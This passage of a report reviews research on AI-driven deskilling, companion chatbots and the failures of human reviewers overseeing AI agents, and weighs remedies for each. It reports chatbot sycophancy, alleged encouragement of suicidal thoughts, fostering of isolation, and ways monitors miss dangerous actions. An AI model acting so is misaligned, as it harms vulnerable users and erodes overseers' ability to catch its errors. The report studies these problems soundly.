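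The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.

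A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after it. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after it. The difference between 31.9% and 36.3% was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

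Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI in other examinations, but the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the AI, which would make it more like a habit of waiting for the AI to flag something than a lost skill. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a real loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

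Learning with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with computer-aided detection did better in later examinations, though the retrospective study included only six doctors.

### Learning to program with an assistant

A randomised experiment can show what AI use causes, because chance decides who gets the AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

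The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the available points, though the paper reports it as 17%. They finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

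Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted users into six patterns. In three, people had the AI write or repair their code, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, people asked for explanations or worked out the code for themselves, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. The 12 people in these higher-scoring groups averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. But they chose how to use the assistant, so they may have been keener to learn.

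In an early pilot of the experiment, about 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, which is a different kind of dependence. In a second pilot, with stricter warnings, about 25% used it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial with a similar result. Among about a thousand high-school students, access to a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. The paper also describes a trial in which 968 people did the practising themselves and the AI only coached them, and their ability to communicate with empathy improved by almost one standard deviation. People seem to learn less when AI does the exercise for them than when it comments on their work.

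### The essay study

The best-known study of AI and thinking is among the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how far signals from different parts of the brain vary together. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. The researchers reported that this group remained less engaged.

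Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The study ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on its brain data and doesn't clearly explain how it corrected for their number. Without correction, 1,000 tests at the usual threshold would produce about 50 positive results by chance. Weaker connectivity can also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, so it doesn't show that people were thinking less. The study also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the last session.

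The quoting result also has a simpler explanation, since people remember sentences they wrote better than sentences they pasted. Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that the study cannot show whether habitual use changes how people think in the long term.

No study has yet randomly assigned people to use AI and followed them for years. The programming experiment shows that AI caused the effect it measured, but it lasted only about an hour. Because the Polish study observed real work, it can't isolate the effect of AI. A hospital group could run a better study by introducing an AI system at its sites in random order and regularly testing how all its doctors perform without it.

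### Do we still need the skill?

People have always given up skills that machines made unnecessary. Few shop assistants can add a long column of figures in their heads, and customers are no worse off. Someone could say the same of diagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which doctors scored 74% on written cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%. If the machine is that much better, perhaps the doctor's skill matters less than it did. (Real patients, unlike written cases, don't arrive with the relevant facts already picked out.)

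The reply works for the shop assistant because nobody relies on her to catch the till's mistakes. It fails when people lose the skill they need to notice that the system is wrong. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers and a reviewer catches half, so 10 get through. If her skill fades until she catches only a quarter, 15 get through, and the AI would have to cut its own errors from 20 to about 13 to make up for her decline. A fast-improving system might well do that, and then society loses nothing on average, but the remaining errors may be the ones that only an expert would have recognised.

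The programming result is worrying because an overseer of AI-written code has to find errors. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses its title term for this shortfall, defining a person's cognitive debt as all the work she has produced with AI that she could not reproduce, check or correct alone. The debt causes her no trouble as long as the AI is right.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests that students who delegate more to AI become less able to work alone and so delegate even more, though it presents this as a possibility, not a finding. It did find that older and more experienced students were not necessarily more careful. The automated plants Bainbridge described could at first rely on operators who had once run them by hand, but a profession that trains its beginners on AI will eventually run out of people who learned to do the work without it.

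### Four weeks with a chatbot

Most people don't use chatbots mainly for company. In a 2025 analysis of conversations with its chatbot, Anthropic classed 2.9% as emotional, a category that included advice and coaching, and under 0.5% as companionship or role-play. Teenagers may use chatbots differently. In a Common Sense Media survey the same year, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, though the survey used the term broadly. Even a small share of conversations can involve many people, some of whom may use a chatbot mostly for such conversations.

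The largest experiment on this question came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to a text chatbot, one with a neutral voice or one with an engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

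Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these. An earlier summary of the same trial described some differences between voice and text, which still appear in older news reports. With about 327 people in each voice group, a simple comparison would usually detect a difference of around 0.2 standard deviations but could miss smaller ones. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier.

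People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all the measures, whichever group they were in. This does not establish that heavy use is harmful, because the amount of use was not randomly assigned. A lonely person has more reason to talk to a chatbot, and a bad month could increase both her loneliness and her use. Heavy use is still a useful warning sign, because a company can observe it without knowing the cause.

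### Does it help lonely people?

An experiment with a proper comparison group found little harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to people's social lives. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships, but they may have differed from the others to begin with.

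The benefits are also uncertain. PsyPost reports a study in which talking to Replika, an app marketed as a friend who always listens, eased loneliness. But people can feel better after a conversation and still be as lonely a month later. In a 2026 experiment with new college students, described by 404 Media, texting a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness, but talking to a chatbot did not. The abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, describes the chatbot as "highly supportive", so it probably didn't fail because it was cold or clumsy.

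The same laboratory followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that those who reported more chatbot use were also lonelier. The MIT trial found the same pattern, and in both studies it is unclear whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. A chatbot could still be better than an evening alone, which may be the fair comparison for someone who has nobody to text.

### Delusions, suicides and lawsuits

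Some families say that a chatbot contributed to a death. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot repeatedly urged him to seek help. An earlier suit against Character.AI, which runs a companion app, concerned the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so the courts did not decide whether the app caused the alleged harm.

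Other reports describe people who came to believe, over long conversations, that they had made a great discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. Some of the replies in the transcripts were plainly bad, but the transcripts can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A person who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot for hours because he is ill, and the chatbot may then make him worse.

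OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures don't measure how many people the chatbot harms.

At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of 800 million chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many people who die will therefore have used a chatbot recently, and some will have told it how they felt. If chatbots raised the rate by a few per cent, there would be thousands more deaths a year, but nobody could detect the increase from individual cases. Researchers would need to compare similar people with different exposure to chatbots, using records that mostly belong to the companies.

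### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users protested, some grieving as if for a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and people protested again.

A study of 1,482 social media posts from the first protest (Lai's *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, 2026) found two kinds of attachment. Some people had built their work around the model, and others had a relationship with it. Many resented having no choice. People who post in protest are not typical users, so the study is better evidence of why people were angry than of how common the anger was.

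GPT-4o was also the model that OpenAI had found too sycophantic a few months earlier. If users love a model partly for its faults, a company that corrects those faults takes away something they love. The ability to withdraw a system is one of the most basic safeguards, but in August 2025 OpenAI reversed a withdrawal after a few days of protest. OpenAI had withdrawn the model because of a product launch. A company that had found a serious danger would presumably hold out longer, but it would still face pressure from its customers.

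### When the relationship changes what people want

Developers usually try to align a model with what its users want. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that this treats people's preferences as stable and as formed outside their dealings with the AI, even though preferences change over a long relationship and the AI helps shape them. The paper uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning an AI system with people's goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and emotional life influence each other.

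A man might tell a companion chatbot that he wants to make friends. It is kind to him every evening, he goes out less, and after a year he says he no longer wants friends and is happy as he is. The chatbot has served him well by his current preferences but failed him by his original ones. A system trained to satisfy its user could produce this outcome without planning to isolate him, because it is easier to please someone who wants only the chatbot than to find him friends.

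People also change for good reasons, so holding the chatbot to his original wishes isn't a full answer. He might have discovered that he likes solitude. One test is whether he would have approved of the change beforehand, had he known how it would happen. Another is whether he can still try the alternative and come back. Both are hard to apply, but someone else can check the second. If he finds it very hard to spend a week without the chatbot, his claim to be content is weaker evidence that it is good for him.

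This argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often chatbots change people's preferences in this way. The trials above lasted three or four weeks, which is probably too short to find out.

### Rules for companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, also requires such a procedure. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI if it could pass for human, and must remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. The California law also allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

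Knowing that a chatbot was an AI did little to make it less persuasive in the experiments described earlier, and such knowledge may do just as little to prevent attachment. The users who mourned GPT-4o knew it was an AI. Reminders to take a break at least target prolonged use directly, but people can dismiss them as easily as approval prompts.

China's regulator proposed going further in December 2025. Its draft rules would have forbidden companies to design humanlike chatbots with the aim of replacing social contact or creating dependence, and would have required an easy way to leave. These rules come closest to protecting users' freedom to stop, but a regulator would find it hard to prove a company's aim. It would be easier to measure how many heavy users try to cut down and fail.

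## Which safeguards work with the way people behave?

Reminders to take breaks and warnings about automation bias rely on people to behave better while their circumstances stay the same. Other remedies change what people see, how much work they have, or how much harm their mistakes can do. Knowing what a particular overseer lacks helps in choosing between these remedies.

### Sixty files a day

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of a system she oversees. She needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, which she lacks if the stop button is broken. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and what would avert it. She needs self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which she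 lacks if her job is so dull that her mind can't help wandering. She also needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as sufficient for moral responsibility. An overseer who couldn't have known about an error is therefore not morally responsible for missing it, although Elish's cases show that the overseer may be blamed anyway. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the job, so the conditions work better as a checklist than as a measurement.

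Suppose a benefits officer reviews an AI system's recommendations to grant, refuse or stop payments, and gets 60 files a day. After breaks, meetings and phone calls she has six hours left, or 6 minutes per file. To check a recommendation properly, she has to compare the claimant's payslips, bank statements and letters with what the system recorded, which takes 20 minutes. (These numbers are invented.)

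She has causal power, because she can change any recommendation, and she wants to get the decisions right. Her self-control is doubtful by mid-afternoon. But she lacks epistemic access from the first file of the morning, because in 6 minutes she can read the system's summary but little of the evidence behind it. Checking all 60 files would take 20 hours. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent, but that wouldn't help her, since she already is.

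In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

### Thinking before the answer appears

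If a reviewer records her own judgement before she sees the AI's, she can't start from the AI's answer and adjust too little. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, devices that make people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to get it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The AI was right 75% of the time. These are the results for finding the ingredient to remove:

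| | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| AI with explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| AI with forced reflection | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forced reflection helped people resist bad advice, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people without AI. It also didn't make them significantly more accurate overall, because they made less use of good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time without forced reflection and 67% with it. As a rough estimate, forced reflection would therefore lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time. An employer might accept that loss if the errors prevented were serious enough.

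People dislike being forced to reflect, though this dislike is easy to overstate. They rated the designs that forced reflection as more complex, and people who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But they wanted to use the forced designs only slightly less than the others (3.6 against 3.8 out of 5), and that difference could easily be chance. The three forced designs also didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show that recording a judgement first works better than simply waiting.

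Later results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance when predicting diabetes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce the bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* mentions work suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

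Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the method on AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. They asked some of their 214 participants to identify the assumptions behind a plan, some to consider what would happen if a step changed, some to do both, and some to do neither. According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". But people asked only about assumptions relied on the AI significantly less than people asked only what-if questions, and not significantly less than people asked no questions. In one of the paper's statistical models, people asked about assumptions were less accurate than people asked no questions.

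Forced reflection would probably backfire for the benefits officer. If she spent 2 minutes on each file writing down her own view, that would take two of her six hours and leave 4 minutes per file for the evidence.

### Explanations that are cheaper than the task

People often take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and don't read it closely, even though it is meant to help them see where the AI went wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made more mistakes when they saw wrong AI suggestions than when they saw no suggestions. This happened whether the AI gave only a label, added its reasoning or highlighted parts of the text.

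Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the answer unchecked. If checking takes as much work as the task, an explanation saves them no effort. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its route highlighted.

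The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, where following a line is much easier than searching for a way out. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, because following them was hard work. When the route changed colour after passing through a wall, none of the 15 people in the group accepted a wrong answer.

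That last result is less useful than it looks, because a program that can colour the part of a route that passes through a wall could simply reject the answer. More ordinarily, explanations help people check some claims quickly. If the benefits system linked each figure in its summary to the payslip it came from, the officer could verify an income in seconds, but she still wouldn't notice a payslip that the system had missed. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a paper on decision support for pilots, questions whether the conditions in which explanations help are common in real use.

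How people feel about a display may also be a poor guide to whether it works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that showed what a task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising a coding agent were often very confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure, after running generic checks that couldn't have revealed them.

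### Showing when the AI is unsure

A confidence score helps a reviewer decide which of the AI's answers to check most carefully. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence followed its advice more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. But in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, a message that appeared when the AI was unsure worked no better than an explanation alone. A score also can't help with errors that the AI makes confidently, and it may make matters worse, because people in an experiment described earlier put in less effort when the AI was confident.

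Sterz and colleagues describe a more ambitious approach called conformal prediction. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from the set. But the 95% is an average over all cases, so the system may be right less often in the cases it decides alone. The 95% also holds only while new cases resemble the ones developers used to calibrate the system.

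### Planted errors

An employer can find out how many errors a reviewer catches by adding known errors to the work she checks. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same test for reviewers of AI agents' work, with a break, a change of task or retraining for those who miss too many errors.

Measuring how well one person catches errors takes many planted errors. If the officer gets one a day and catches 10 out of 20 in a month, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A team of 20 officers would see 400 in the same month, enough to measure the team's rate to within about 5 percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can feel like surveillance, and measuring teams would also reduce that feeling.

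Planted errors might also improve vigilance by making errors less rare. Planting errors in six of the officer's 60 files would raise the share of faulty files to about 1 in 10. In the earlier signal detection example, a reviewer caught 46% of errors when 10% of files were faulty, but only 10% of errors when 1% were. Checking the planted files would take a tenth of her time. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, her score will overstate how well she catches real ones. Someone must also make sure that no planted error reaches a claimant.

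### Rest, practice, training and pay

Breaks, rotation between tasks and shorter shifts protect self-control. But rest alone may not help much, because the testers in Anthropic's study approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. A lower workload can help more, because it also gives people time to look at the evidence. But if the officer spent 20 minutes on each file, she could review only 18 a day, and the office would need more than three times as many officers.

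Regular practice without AI, like the hands-on practice Bainbridge wanted for plant operators, preserves the knowledge reviewers need to spot errors, but nobody seems to have tested how much practice they need. Practicing on current cases can also harm the people they serve. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, inexperienced doctors found more growths with the AI than without it, so their patients might do worse on practice days. Practicing on old cases with known answers would avoid this risk.

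Training seems to work best when it includes the system's actual mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that this can help people spot errors later, though they also note that the benefits of training have been inconsistent. The aim of the training matters too. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a programme that reduced bias in how people took advice and led them to take more of it. That helps people who rely on advice too little but could harm those who rely on it too much.

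Paying people more for correct answers helps somewhat. In the maze studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. An employer who plants errors knows the correct answers in advance, and so could also give the immediate feedback that helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

Other incentives often discourage checking. An officer with a daily target loses time whenever she looks closely. If she also has to write a report when she overrules the system, but not when she agrees with it, she has another reason to agree. Mitchell and colleagues would remove volume targets and bar people from giving approvals that benefit them. These changes protect fitting intentions and may cost less than new software, but managers have to accept slower work.

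### Asking less of the reviewer

All the remedies so far are meant to make people better at catching errors. An organisation can also arrange the work so that it relies less on people to catch them.

A benefits office can make its actions reversible. For example, it could write to the claimant and wait 14 days before stopping a payment. The claimant knows her own income better than any officer, so she can spot a mistake more easily. But this relies on her attention instead of an officer's, and someone who is ill or reads the language poorly may miss the letter. Undoing an action also doesn't undo its consequences. If the claimant loses her home while her payment is stopped, restoring the payment won't return the home. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists this problem among the ways AI agents fail.

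An organisation can also limit what the system may do. An agent without access to a company's customer records can't delete them, however tired its user is. Many companies already limit how long agents run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The organisation should set such limits by default, because few participants in Yan's study chose firm rules for themselves. However, these limits reduce the amount of useful work the system does.

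Automatic checks can take over tasks that need no judgement, such as checking that the figures add up or that a payslip carries the claimant's name. They can sometimes do more. For example, Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

The officer could then concentrate on the decisions that can do the most harm. If 15 of her 60 files are refusals or stopped payments, she can spend 20 minutes on each and has an hour left for three grants chosen at random. The other 42 grants go through with only automatic checks. This gives her epistemic access to the decisions that could leave someone without money. In a year of 250 working days, she would also check 750 grants, enough to show whether the system often makes mistakes in them. These checks can find errors that complaints would miss, because a claimant who gets too little might complain, but one who gets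 too much probably won't and may later have to pay it back.

How well this works depends on choosing the right cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other. Out of 60 files, the officer would have to review about 24 with the first system and 18 with the second, and has time for 18. A buyer who compared only the systems' accuracy would miss this difference.

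### How aviation designed around error

During the Second World War, American bomber pilots sometimes pulled up the wheels just after landing when they meant to raise the flaps, the movable panels on the wings. The two controls were close together and felt alike. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis suggested changing the controls rather than telling pilots to be more careful. Knobs of different shapes would let pilots tell the controls apart by touch. American rules for airliners still require a wheel-shaped knob on the control for the wheels.

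Airlines and regulators later applied the same thinking to the whole job. Crews use checklists because people forget steps, their working hours are limited because people get tired, and a second pilot cross-checks the first. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially, which lets others fix hazards before they kill someone. Commercial flying is now many times safer than it was in the 1970s, but better engines, navigation and weather forecasts account for part of that, so it's unclear how much comes from designing around error. The Air France 447 crash shows that this approach can leave pilots badly prepared for the rare occasions when the automation disconnects and they have to take over.

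The comparison with AI is limited because an aircraft type stays in service for decades, giving the industry time to learn from its failures, whereas a company may replace an AI model within months. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the scale, complexity and opacity of current AI systems call for new forms of oversight, although research on aviation and other industries has addressed many of the same questions. Still, an AI developer could adopt some of aviation's methods now, including confidential reports of near misses and limits on how long a person reviews without a break.

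### Does this only move the trust to another machine?

If people can't reliably check an AI system, it may seem odd to trust a second system to do it. The second system can also fail, and having it may make people less careful.

The safeguards on Boeing's 737 MAX depended on a single sensor and on pilots reacting as the designers imagined. Software automatically pushed the nose down when the sensor reported that the plane was flying at too steep an angle. Boeing assumed that if the software misfired, pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. False readings triggered the software on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

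An automatic check has a big advantage over a tired reviewer because engineers can test it on thousands of known errors before anyone depends on it. If the check is a simple rule, such as one that stops any payment above a limit, they can also work out exactly when it will apply. A check that uses a language model is harder to predict and may share the blind spots of the system it checks.

A checker lets more errors through when it shares the system's blind spots. If a system makes 100 errors and an independent checker catches 90% of them, 10 get through. But if the checker can't detect half the errors because it learned from the same data, and catches 90% of the rest, 55 get through. A test made up mostly of errors the checker can detect would give little warning of this. A check is therefore much more useful if it works differently from the system, for example by comparing a claimed income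 with tax records instead of asking a similar model whether it looks right.

The objection is right that trust moves, but it moves to something people can test in advance. Somebody still has to run the tests, examine the failures and decide when to switch the system off. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time. It can reveal problems that no single file shows, such as one group being refused more often than another. It also suits people better, because they can take days over it. But it needs people with the power to stop the system. An automatic check also can't decide whether an unusual claimant deserves an exception.

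### Comparing the remedies

Most of the evidence comes from short experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that empirical research on oversight consists largely of controlled studies of artificial tasks, and that researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI at work. The ratings below therefore show how well researchers have tested each remedy, not how much it would help.

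| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Quality of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced reflection | Starting from the AI's answer | Moderate: several experiments with conflicting results | Time, and less use of good advice |
| Explanations | Not seeing why an answer is wrong | Moderate: help when checking is much easier than the task | Can make a wrong answer more convincing |
| Displayed uncertainty | Attention spread too evenly | Moderate: mixed experiments | Less scrutiny of confident errors |
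| Planted errors | Not knowing how much reviewers miss | Weak for AI review: mostly proposals | Reviewing time and surveillance |
| Breaks and rotation | Fatigue | Weak for AI review: mostly inferred from other work | More staff |
| Lower workload | No time to examine the evidence | Weak: few direct tests, but simple arithmetic supports it | Many more staff |
| Practice without AI | Loss of skill | Weak: little evidence on how much people need | Slower or worse work during practice |
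| Training on real errors | Not knowing what to look for | Moderate: inconsistent benefits | Staff time and regular updates |
| Incentives | Little reason to check | Moderate: small payments help in experiments | Needs known right answers |
| Reversible actions | Errors noticed too late | Weak: little direct testing | Delay, and consequences that remain |
| Limits on the system | Harmful actions that nobody stops | Weak as a tested remedy, but the logic is clear | Less useful automation |
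| Automatic checks | Errors that people miss | Moderate: strong results in Anthropic's own test | Shared blind spots and upkeep |
| Review of a few consequential cases | Attention spread too thinly | Weak to moderate: depends on choosing the right cases | Errors among cases nobody reviews |

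## Do AI developers neglect human psychology, including their own?

Researchers have tested few of these remedies on people who oversee AI at work, and Mitchell and colleagues hold developers partly responsible. Their position paper makes the strongest current case that companies building AI agents neglect the people who supervise those agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising them wears down the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires.

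### How oversight might wear people down

Someone who uses an AI agent has to check its work while trying to finish her own. To check it properly, she must keep the plan in mind, remember what the agent has already done and foresee what each step might break, while new information arrives faster than she can read it. So she takes shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Like Bainbridge's operators, she then has too little knowledge and practice to step in when something goes wrong.

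Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers could slow this decline but mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput. An agent can score well on all three while exhausting its overseer.

The central claim combines two effects, fading attention and fading skill, that need different evidence. Attention can fade within an hour and return after a rest. Anthropic's test suggests that attention does fade, since people refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Skill usually takes longer to fade, and the colonoscopy studies from Poland and Norway gave mixed evidence of skill loss.

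Most studies of skill also look at people who use AI to do a task, but the claim is about people who check an AI's work. Programmers who asked their AI assistant for explanations did at least as well on a later quiz as those who worked alone, so careful checking might build skill. Testing the claim would require comparing people who supervise agents for a year with similar people who do the same work themselves.

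### Will people adapt, or better technology help?

One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will get used to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This argument rests on how the tools differ, not on an experiment. They also cite users' own accounts of losing concentration, and brain recordings from the essay study by Kosmyna and colleagues, which is too weak to add much. Finally, they say agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They cite research finding that efforts to improve models' reasoning made the models more likely to make up tools or misuse real ones, but this isn't evidence of how fast people adapt.

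People are already adapting. Experienced users of Claude Code supervise it differently from beginners, but nobody has shown whether this makes their work safer or more dangerous.

Another objection is that better explanations and records of the agent's actions will give overseers what they need. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and experiments support this. They also argue that no display can fix an exhausting schedule or make an unqualified reviewer competent, which is hard to dispute. But their reply has little force against tools that leave people with fewer decisions, which is how Anthropic used its classifier, and they recommend automatic checks for things that need no judgement.

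The last objection is that alignment will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that this relies on future abilities nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety policies require oversight now. Mitchell and colleagues also argue, on conceptual grounds, that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They warn that training on human approval would pass on the approvers' weaknesses. Experiments on flattery support this warning, but they tested chatbots giving advice, not agents taking actions.

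Imperfect alignment can still matter more than a weak reviewer. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, and human reviewers let about 8.6 of those 10 through. If better training cut the harmful requests from 10 to 1, at most 1 would get through even without a reviewer. A reviewer would still be useful if that request could do enormous damage, but people find rare errors harder to catch.

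### Who studies the human side?

*Affective Preconditions for AI Safety* (Kim, 2026) makes the broader accusation that AI safety researchers track the progress of AI systems very precisely but have "no comparable measurement for the human side". This is wrong if it means that nobody measures how AI affects people.

*Our Research Agenda*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists human influence as one of six risk areas, alongside cyberattacks and autonomous systems. The institute studies persuasion, deception and emotional attachment, mainly through experiments with people. It also plans to track widespread over-reliance on AI as part of its work on society's resilience.

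In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes trials with nearly 100,000 people. About 77,000 of them took part in the 2025 persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, so most had only a single, short conversation. Better evidence about dependence comes from a smaller trial, in which 3,500 people spent a month using AI systems that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. People came to want more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood at the time but had no lasting psychological or social benefit. People became most attached to systems that encouraged a relationship only moderately.

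Developers have also produced some of the best evidence against their own products. Anthropic measured how rarely people refuse dangerous commands, Google DeepMind ran the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, and OpenAI worked on the four-week chatbot trial. The charge of neglect is therefore more plausible when applied to how developers use such findings, especially in deciding whether to release a model.

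### Which findings can delay a release?

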